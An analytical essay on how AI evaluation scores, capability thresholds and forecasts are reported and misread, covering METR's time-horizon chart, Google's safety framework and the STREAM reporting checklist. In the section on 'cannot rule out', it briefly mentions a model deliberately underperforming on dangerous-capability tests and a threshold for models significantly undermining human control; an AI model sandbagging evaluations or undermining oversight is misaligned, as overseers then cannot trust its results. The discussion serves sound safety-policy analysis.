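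To see why, suppose that a disaster would cost each of ten players €15, and that a contribution costs €1. If the threshold is known to be 150 contributions and the group has made 149, one more saves its giver €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more contribution lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it and €1.50 to the whole group. Everyone would be better off if all of them contributed, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

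In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Dannenberg and other colleagues (2015) found that an uncertain threshold made groups less successful in a related game, especially when players did not know the probabilities. The result has held up in several experiments, although overlapping groups of researchers ran all of them.

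The players understood the odds and acted in their own interest, so a clearer explanation of the uncertainty would not have helped. This matters for AI because nobody knows which level of ability would make a catastrophe likely, and a company that holds back its model bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. The comparison is loose, because the players were equals who decided at the same time, whereas AI companies differ in strength, watch each other's releases and answer to governments. A company can also set itself an exact capability threshold, but this does not reduce the uncertainty about where the danger begins.

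Climate researchers disagree about whether talk of thresholds motivates people. Robert Kopp and colleagues object in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) that the term "tipping point" covers very different processes, some neither sudden nor irreversible. They also argue that abstract and uncertain threats do little to prompt action, and that a focus on tipping points can draw attention away from harm already happening. Researchers who favour the term, including Timothy Lenton and other contributors to the *Global Tipping Points Report* (2023), reply in effect that some parts of the climate system do have tipping points and that governments need to prepare for them.

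The experimental evidence is thin and supports neither side strongly. Christina Nadeau and colleagues (2024) gave Norwegians information about either climate tipping points or climate change in general, and the tipping point information raised concern somewhat more. This is evidence against the worry that the term leaves people unmoved, but a small rise in concern is only weak evidence that they will act. The objection that the term covers different things also applies to "threshold" in AI, which can mean a developer's rule, a score on a test or the start of real danger.

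### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

Developers who treat a model as dangerous before they are sure will sometimes be wrong. Many people expect repeated false alarms to make the public stop listening. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected, and injured 14% to 32% more, in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found no relation between a county's false-alarm rate and what its residents did. Residents did not know their county's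 rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

The places compared may also differ in other ways, such as housing or the hour at which tornadoes strike. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) controlled the false alarm rate directly. Their participants decided over many trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program that sometimes gave false alarms. Both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions, the low ones because a program that rarely gives a false alarm will miss more freezing nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more and made better decisions.

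Fear of raising a false alarm is therefore a good reason to state how likely the danger is, but a weak reason to withhold an uncertain warning. Tornado warnings are only a loose guide to AI warnings, because people in a county know by evening whether a tornado came. When Anthropic applies safeguards to a model as a precaution and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed. Some will count it as a false alarm anyway, and how that affects their response to the next warning is unknown.

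### Words and numbers for uncertainty

Developers often express uncertainty in words, such as "unlikely" or "cannot rule out". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, gives its words fixed meanings, such as a probability of at least 90% for "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages understood sentences from the panel's reports. People consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

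This is one of the better-replicated findings here, since it appeared in many countries and confirmed what Budescu and colleagues had found in the United States in 2009. The numbers would probably have a similar effect in AI reports, because those readers also have to guess what a writer means by a word. The size of the misreading may differ, especially for a phrase like "cannot rule out", which sets no upper or lower limit. One reader could take it to mean a 1% chance and another 40%, and both readings would fit the words.

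Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as some communicators fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts, such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement that they were uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A verbal statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

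The pattern held across several topics, though a single team ran all five experiments. Imai, Pace and colleagues studied a different outcome, how consumers respond to information about the climate impact of what they buy, and also concluded that communicating scientific uncertainty need not backfire.

Ranges for AI results can be much wider than the ones in those experiments. An official unemployment figure might be off by a few per cent of its value, whereas the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than 12 times the bottom. A reader may reasonably conclude from such a range that the measurement is poor, and would then be right to trust the figure less. Readers would have trusted a precise number without the range more than they should.

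## Do policymakers and other informed readers misread AI results?

The experiments on growth and proportions mostly tested students and members of the public. Officials, legislative staff, investors and journalists might read a model report more carefully. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing them an AI evaluation score and asking what it meant. The claim that policymakers mistakenly read scores as proportional is therefore an inference from experiments on how officials judge other kinds of evidence, and from the public record of how informed people have read one famous AI chart and forecast AI progress.

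Surveys of officials' opinions are a poor substitute for testing how officials read AI results. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. About half (52%) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. But these answers don't show who would misread a score, because officials who know they are uninformed may ask someone to explain it, while those who feel informed may confidently get it wrong. The survey also left out state and federal officials, who are more likely to receive model reports.

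### Experiments on officials

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested staff of the World Bank and of the British government's aid department. In one task, staff chose between a policy with a certain result and a gamble that would save the same number of lives on average. About three-quarters of the World Bank staff chose the certain policy when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only about a third did when they were described as deaths. In another task, staff interpreted a small table of numbers. They did worse when the numbers were about the minimum wage than when the same numbers were about a skin cream, and their errors tended to match their political views. Discussing the problem with colleagues reduced some of the errors.

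Readers of an AI report could judge the same score differently depending on whether it is described as "40% of the way to the threshold" or "60% short of it". Officials who already think AI is overhyped may also read the same table differently from officials who already fear it.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing providers of public services, some of them labelled as public or private. The politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation, as ordinary citizens did in similar experiments. Giving them more evidence strengthened the effect of their prior views, which the researchers had expected it to weaken. In a later study, Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found that politicians who had to justify their answers relied more on their prior views and less on the figures. A longer model report, or a requirement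 to explain a decision, may therefore not correct a misreading.

At workshops on evaluating development programmes, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers to estimate how well a programme worked, then showed them evidence and asked them to estimate again. The participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they took too little account of how uncertain the evidence was. The second finding matters more for AI results, because the intervals around them can be very wide. The effect of the bias toward good news is harder to predict, since a strong score on a hacking test is good news to an investor and bad news to a security official.

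Working with evidence or making public decisions for a living did little to protect these people from familiar errors. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) found that sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as other people to several errors of judgement, including putting more money into failing projects. But none of these experiments had officials extend a growth trend or judge how far a score was from a threshold. Officials may well make the proportional reading too, but the experiments can't show how often.

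### The reception of METR's chart

METR's time-horizon chart is the best-documented case of informed people reading an AI result. It plots the length of task at which each model is expected to succeed half the time. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from spring 2026, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and AI companies compete for the longest horizon. The chart also reaches governments. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

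In January 2026, one of the main authors of the original paper published a list of corrections through METR. Two of them concern what the number measures:

- *A time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.* It describes how much human labour the model can replace with a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon usually takes much less than five hours when it succeeds.
- *Doubling the horizon does not double automation.* A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

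The second correction can make a large difference. Suppose an agent needs help ten times during a project, and each problem takes a person six minutes, for a total of an hour. A better agent with double the horizon needs help only five times, but if each problem takes ten minutes, the person still spends 50 minutes helping.

A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than five hours. The METR author points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a five-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of about six minutes or less. METR's tests have too few tasks to confirm such a figure.

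The author also thinks readers trust the estimates too much. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. The author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR (2026) also disclosed that it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

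Results also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than on software tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on computer-use tasks.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it in several ways. METR later recommended the article for its account of common misunderstandings. The writer Derek Thompson quotes Von Arx's remark in a list of myths about the chart.

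### How the caveats get lost

One of the METR paper's authors told MIT Technology Review to expect the caveats to get lost in the hype whatever METR did. That had already happened on social media. Marcus points out in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper did not claim that its findings applied to tasks in general, but that people posting about it did.

Careful journalists also leave out caveats. The article in The Star, based on an afternoon at METR's office, correctly explains that task length means the time a human expert takes, and says that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. But it introduces the chart as an attempt to track how long agents could work before getting stuck, which is close to the first misreading in METR's January list. It also says an agent can complete the tasks "reliably", without mentioning that the success rate is 50%.

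Two accurate descriptions of the results in METR's November 2026 update could leave very different impressions on readers who saw only one of them. METR's title put the rapid improvement first. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's second article on the chart, had a headline saying that models lag on tasks that require judgement "despite rapid gains".

The results on designing new AI evaluations can also make models seem either far from being able to do this work or close to it. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design within a year. According to Newsroom America, people also disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's original tasks and the work that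 OpenAI's employees give their models.

People have also used METR's work to support opposite views. The Star reports that optimists took the time-horizon chart as evidence that AI able to do most human work was close, while people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Sceptics preferred a trial METR published in 2025, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools. METR later estimated that the tools probably made developers about 20% faster, so anyone who treated the first result as a lasting fact about AI was soon out of date. These choices of evidence fit the experiments on politicians, but nobody has measured how many readers changed their minds after seeing either result.

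### Is the chart good enough to rely on?

Some critics think the main mistake was to take the chart seriously at all. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart's spread shows how easily experts support flawed research when it fits a story they already accept.

Witkin's strongest objections concern METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR collected only about three successful attempts per task, recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Many worked on tasks outside their speciality. METR's own engineers solved some problems from its code 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had recruited, so a task that METR counts as five hours could take a specialist only one. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the software tasks from METR's main collection have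 public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

If METR's task times were wrong by the same proportion on every task, the growth rate would not change. Witkin argues that specialists would probably save more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the chart exaggerates growth. This could matter, but growth would still be fast even if the error were large. The original trend, a doubling every seven months over about six years, amounts to roughly ten doublings. If METR's times were five times too long for the longest tasks and correct for the shortest, about eight doublings would remain, or one every nine months. If the times for the longest tasks were 18 times too long, about six would remain, or one a year.

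The chart could instead understate growth if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out. One reader who replied to Witkin argued that the chart clearly contains some information, so the useful question is how much it should change people's views.

The hardest question is how far the trend applies to other work. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are more like real jobs. Naam finds a large gap between projections from the chart and the results AI companies report on their own research tasks. A policymaker could accept METR's doubling time and still overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

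### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts provide a different kind of evidence because they can later be checked against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

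In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. They estimated that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario.

| Forecaster | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
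| Todd | Models score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Cotra | The longest time horizon is about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Progress follows *AI 2027* | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |

Cotra made her forecast on January 14, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-term trend would have given a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a range from about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) to 40 (her 80th). By March 5, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

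The horizon had not yet passed 24 hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, so the new estimate alone was weak evidence that she had been wrong. She also relied on the model's success on long tasks, including solving 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and on agents having built a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications. METR may never be able to settle the original forecast because its measurements become so unreliable above 16 hours.

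Cotra knew that horizons were compounding but chose a growth rate that now looks too low, so this was not a case of exponential growth bias. Going from 5 hours to 24 in a year means doubling about every five months, while going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December means doubling about every three and a quarter months. A reader who understands exponential growth can still make a large error by using last year's doubling time. Todd also says his forecasts extended existing trends.

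Todd's FrontierMath forecast looks worse in points than it might on another scale, because test scores rise fastest through the middle of the S-curve. The superforecasters misjudged revenue, which also depends on prices and customers, so their error isn't direct evidence that they misread a test result.

The forecasters who overestimated the pace of progress had usually started from a bold prediction. If progress ran at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, two years of progress in the scenario would take two years and eight months. The size of the error depends on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo got figures between 58% and 84% of the predicted pace by averaging their results in different ways, whereas Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found on internal work.

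Some well-known predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted only one as correct. It said that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses, so some of its misses could fit Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts often came true late.

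### Do readers err in one direction?

The forecasts tend to underestimate AI, but they are weaker evidence of a general bias than you might expect from the number of forecasters. They cover much the same 18 months, when progress sped up on several measures, so most people who expected the old pace to continue were wrong for the same reason. If progress had slowed instead, many of the same forecasts would have overestimated it.

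By contrast, errors about present-day models are often overestimates. Someone who thinks that a 12-hour horizon means 12 hours of reliable, independent work on any subject overestimates the model. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down. Many people plausibly overrate today's AI and underrate next year's, as Lammers and colleagues' coronavirus results would suggest, but the evidence about AI comes from different people answering different questions. An experiment to test this would have to ask the same readers about both current and future AI.

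Clear examples of the proportional reading are rare, and one shows why it need not lead to complacency. In the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, Akimov put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours and called it "24% of the way" to the 60-hour milestone for a superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. That is correct in hours, but horizons grow by doubling. Starting from a horizon of one hour, about what the best model had in early 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed almost four of the six doublings needed, which put it about 65% of the way there.

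Akimov nevertheless forecast that models would reach 60 hours by July 2026, eight months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. Although he described the distance to 60 hours as a proportion, he used an accelerating curve to predict the date. He also calculated a doubling time of 49 days from just two models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. The same calculation gives 64 days with METR's later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. It gives no growth with the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, because GPT-5.2's horizon was already about six and a half hours.

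## How should a result short of a threshold be reported and read?

People who misread METR's chart often had to guess what its numbers meant. A developer can reduce that guesswork by publishing, with a score, what result would have changed its conclusion and what it will do next. Developers have standard phrases for models that fall short of a capability threshold, but the same phrase can lead to new safeguards at one company and only to more testing at another.

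### Alert thresholds

An *alert threshold* is a result, set in advance below the capability threshold, that triggers closer study. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert should go off when a model might reach a *critical capability level* (Google's term for a capability threshold) before the company's next full assessment. The right alert threshold therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how often the company fully assesses them.

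Suppose a company would judge a model dangerous if it scored 80% on a hacking test, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds of success triple between one full assessment and the next, the alert has to go off at 57% (odds of 4 to 3). If progress becomes twice as fast, or the company tests half as often, the odds rise ninefold between assessments and the alert has to go off at 31%. Allowing for an elicitation gap would lower the alert level further.

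On these assumptions, scores could rise from 31% to 80% with the next model, before anyone ran the full tests again. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing safety buffer.

### What do Google's findings commit it to?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against critical levels in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For CBRN weapons and loss of control, the report also covers *tracked capability levels*, which Google introduced in April for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability.

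The report is more than 90 pages long and includes outside testing in all three areas of misuse. That is a big change from 2025, when Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager".

What each finding commits Google to is set out in the framework:

| Finding | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| No level reached | Nothing more, because it deems the risk acceptable for development and release |
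| Alert threshold reached | Assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan |
| Tracked level reached | Assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and have an internal body approve it before release |
| Critical level reached | The same, supported by a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) |

An alert does not always lead to new safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include changing the alert threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Readers could tell from this that the model was strong enough to need a closer look, but not how far it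 was from the critical level. If a later model does not trigger an alert, readers also need to know whether Google has changed the threshold.

Google can release even a model at a critical level if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It may take into account what other companies' models can do. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Google could therefore justify releasing a model that it could not have justified releasing a month earlier on the same test results.

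Some findings are hard to connect to a threshold. One critical level for AI research in Google's framework requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but the framework doesn't quantify "substantially". The Argon report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". To compare the two, a reader needs to know the pace Google measured and the pace that would have met the threshold. Anthropic's equivalent threshold at least specifies a doubling.

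### What does "cannot rule out" mean?

In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with CBRN weapons to require the company's ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and later declared that it had.

Google defines one threshold by what it cannot rule out. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including from its own staff's use of the model. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

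"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. A company may stop being able to rule out a capability because its model has improved, because its tests have saturated, or because it suspects the model of deliberately doing badly on them. The Argon report discusses the last possibility in its section on CBRN weapons. When a company first uses the phrase, readers should ask whether the model changed or the tests stopped working.

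*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) distinguishes preliminary screening signals from confirmed risk determinations. An alert is a screening signal. A "cannot rule out" result is somewhere between the two, and journalists can easily misreport it as either "the model is dangerous" or "the company found no proof of danger".

### What have reviewers found?

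By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewers at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve such policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

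Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. A policy that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

These percentages are as easy to misread as a model's scores. The reviewers checked whether a policy contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company is a third as safe as an airline.

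Vague thresholds also make policies harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but the SaferAI reviewers point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a promise to act at a score of 60% than a promise to act when a model could cause "severe" harm.

McCaslin and colleagues collected several complaints about the evidence in model reports. Some reports claimed that a model was above the "human average" without saying which humans, and some left out human scores. Others gave results only for models with safeguards on, which can understate the danger.

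Companies also disclose different kinds of information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies revealed about their hacking tests. For one company, it lists the test environment, tools and baseline scores. For another, it lists only threat modelling and how the company built the challenges, which would not help a reader interpret a score.

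A conclusion can be right even if the published evidence for it is thin. Outside assessors said roughly this about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to show developers what a report should contain. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The first version covers question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, though most of it would suit other tests. The required information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

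#### Which results count for and against the capability

A developer should say which scores would be strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present (a *rule-in result*) or absent (a *rule-out result*), and whether it chose these scores before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a company announces that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because even novices score 60% and the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the ability.

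A low score can be much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose there is a 50% chance before testing that a model has the capability, and that it would score below 60% only 2% of the time if it has the capability but half the time if it doesn't. A score below 60% then lowers the probability from 50% to about 4%, while a higher score raises it to only 66%.

Poor elicitation can make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. If poor prompting made a capable model score below 60% in three tests out of ten, the same low score would lower the probability to only 38%. The reliability of a rule-out result therefore depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get a high score.

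#### Elicitation and uncertainty

STREAM asks for the model version, which safeguards were on, the prompts and tools, the compute limit, and results under other conditions. The developer should test versions with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On two of OpenAI's chemistry and biology tests, the version of o1 with safeguards did better.

In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a hypothetical model averages 47.3% in the standard setup, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. With better agent software, more compute and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7%. If the 60% mark applied to this test, the model would fall below it in the standard setup and exceed it in the stronger one.

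The standard also recommends reporting the highest score alongside the average, since a single dangerous answer could cause harm. The invented model's best run in the standard setup scored 68.8%.

#### The human baseline and the conclusion

For a human baseline, the developer should give the number of people, their qualifications, how it recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's. It should then connect the scores to its overall conclusion and answer four more questions:

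- What evidence would overturn the conclusion, and did the developer decide this in advance?
- How well does it expect models to do in the near future?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone involved disagree in an important way?

Technical reports rarely include the last two, but they help readers judge how much to trust the conclusion. A finding of "below the threshold" deserves less trust if staff had only two days to interpret the results, or if two of five experts thought the model was over the threshold.

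McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade how a test is reported, so a thorough account of a badly designed test could get full marks. Full marks therefore do not mean that a model is safe. The checklist also has no item for the date of the next test and does not require the previous model's score on the same test.

#### How this compares with CSIS's approach

STREAM starts from the test, while CSIS's ladders and gates start from the attacker and what that attacker still lacks.

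STREAM asks for the kind of attacker, the type of weapon and the capability of concern. One of its sample texts describes a small group with at most undergraduate training in science and about $15,000, but doesn't mention the group's materials or access to a laboratory. A company could satisfy this item without saying whether something else would still stop the group if the model scored 100%.

Google came closer to CSIS's approach in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It worked with experts to estimate what each step of several high-impact cyberattacks costs, then considered how much AI might reduce those costs. A fall in the cost of an attack is easier to connect to real harm than a rise in a test score, though estimating it depends more on expert judgement.

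### Rewriting "40% of expert performance"

Suppose a company announces that its new model "reaches 40% of expert performance" on hacking tasks. The statement below reports the same result in full. The model, the company and the numbers are invented.

> Model X has set off the company's alert threshold for hacking, but it has probably not reached the capability threshold, which is being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Reviewers put the chance that it has at 15%, with individual estimates from 5% to 40%, and the company is applying the safeguards for that threshold as a precaution. The model solved 28 of 100 hacking tasks (95% interval: 20% to 37%), while twelve professional penetration testers, who each tried 20 of the tasks, averaged 70%. The model was tested without safeguards, with a full set of hacking tools and up to 10 million tokens per task. On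 30 tasks chosen at random, raising the limit to 80 million tokens increased its score from 27% to 43% (interval: 27% to 61%), and the score was still rising at that limit. The company had decided before testing that a score of 40% at either limit would set off the alert, and that a score below 15% at the higher limit would be strong evidence that the model lacked the capability. In a simulated attack with nine stages, the model completed the first six in eight of ten runs but never finished, because it could not get from the office computers to the protected servers. A person with that skill could supply the missing step. Six months ago, the previous model solved 12 of the same 100 tasks. At that pace, a model tested in three months would solve about 40 (80% interval: 29 to 51). The company will test again by March 1 and before releasing any stronger model. If a model finishes the simulated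 attack even once, the company will withdraw its judgement that the capability threshold has "probably not" been reached.

The original announcement was accurate, since 28 is 40% of 70. But given chance variation in the model's score alone, the true figure could be from 29% to 54% of expert performance. If the larger token limit raised the score by as many points on all 100 tasks as on the sample, the model would score about 45%, or 64% of expert performance.

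The statement also changes how soon someone would expect models to match the experts' 70%. A reader who knew only the two scores might assume that models will keep gaining 16 points every six months, and so expect them to match the experts in 16 months. If the odds of success instead keep multiplying by the same factor every six months, it would take about 10 months. With the same growth in odds but starting from 45%, the score with the larger token limit, it would take about 6. None of these estimates is for when models will reach the capability threshold, which concerns real networks.

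The forecast assumes that the odds of success keep rising at the same rate. Its range includes only chance variation in the two scores, treated as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. Scores could jump if the next model can reach the protected servers, or the threshold could take much longer to reach if it can't. The 15% is a judgement on which the reviewers disagreed, with estimates from 5% to 40%.

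### What should a reader ask when the details are missing?

Most reports will leave some of this out. These questions can help a reader work out what a bare result can support:

- *40% of what?* Without knowing which of the five meanings applies, a reader can't say whether the model is far behind a typical expert or close to one.
- *Who were the experts?* Look for how many there were, what they specialised in, how long they had and whether a good score earned them anything. If the report gives none of this, the model's own score is more useful than the comparison.
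- *What score would have worried the company, and when did it decide?* If it never named one, or named one after seeing the results, "below the level of concern" is a judgement about this model and not the result of a test the model could have failed.
- *Was the score still rising when testing stopped?* If the report doesn't mention more computing, better tools or a version without safeguards, the result can't show that a capability is absent.
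- *Where did the model fail?* One missing skill is a different situation from general weakness. It also matters whether the likely attackers already have that skill or could hire someone who does.
- *What does this finding require the company to do?* The answer is usually in the safety policy. If the policy requires only further analysis, look for the outcome of that analysis.
- *How did the previous model do on the same test?* A score of 28% means something different after 12% than after 27%.
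- *When is the next test, and will a stronger model come out first?* Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives publication or update dates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, four later Flash models and Gemini 4 Argon. They are between 20 and 89 days apart. Google repeats its full assessment on a later version of a model only if the version is materially more capable and this could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

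When an answer is missing, the reader should put less weight on the score and more on what the company does next. A company that applies stricter safeguards after a reassuring score may have evidence it hasn't published. The missing answer is not itself evidence of danger, since the company may have done the work and left it out.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Journalists and people on social media will cut a statement of this length to a sentence, just as they dropped the caveats on METR's chart. The best defence is to put the threshold's status first, so that the sentence most likely to be quoted is accurate on its own. "Model X has set off the company's alert threshold for hacking" is as short as "Model X reaches 40% of expert performance" and harder to misread as a percentage of the way to danger. But readers could wrongly take an alert to mean that the model is already dangerous.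 Nobody seems to have tested statements like these on readers, so a company could try out a few versions before choosing one.

**A forecast can look more precise than it is.** Few people would have predicted AI progress in 2026 accurately, and readers may trust a developer's number more than they should. But if the company doesn't provide a forecast, readers will make their own, often by extending a straight line. Any forecast the company publishes should include a range and the assumption behind it. The company should also print its last forecast next to the new result. This would show whether its ranges are too narrow and discourage it from forecasting slow progress to make its models look safe.

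**Readers may stop paying attention to repeated warnings.** Research on false alarms supports stating probabilities more than it supports staying silent. The problem is worse for alert thresholds, because once one model sets off an alert, most of its successors probably will too. After the first alert, a company should report what has changed since the last one, such as a newly completed stage of an attack. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce the number of warnings, but the company should then publish the old and new values with its reasons, because readers will otherwise take fewer warnings to mean that the model is safer.

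**Some details in a report could help attackers.** McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out hazardous information if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Their sample test question omits the pathogen's name, the genetic targets and the protocol steps, but still shows how difficult the task is and how long a good answer would be.

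The riskiest item in the invented statement is the missing step, because criminals could learn from it which specialist to recruit. A cautious company could publish only that the model completed six of nine stages and show the outside body the rest. Readers would then have to trust that body's judgement, as they had to when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on research speed. The number of tasks, the experts' scores, the token limits and the date of the next test would rarely help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to leave them out.

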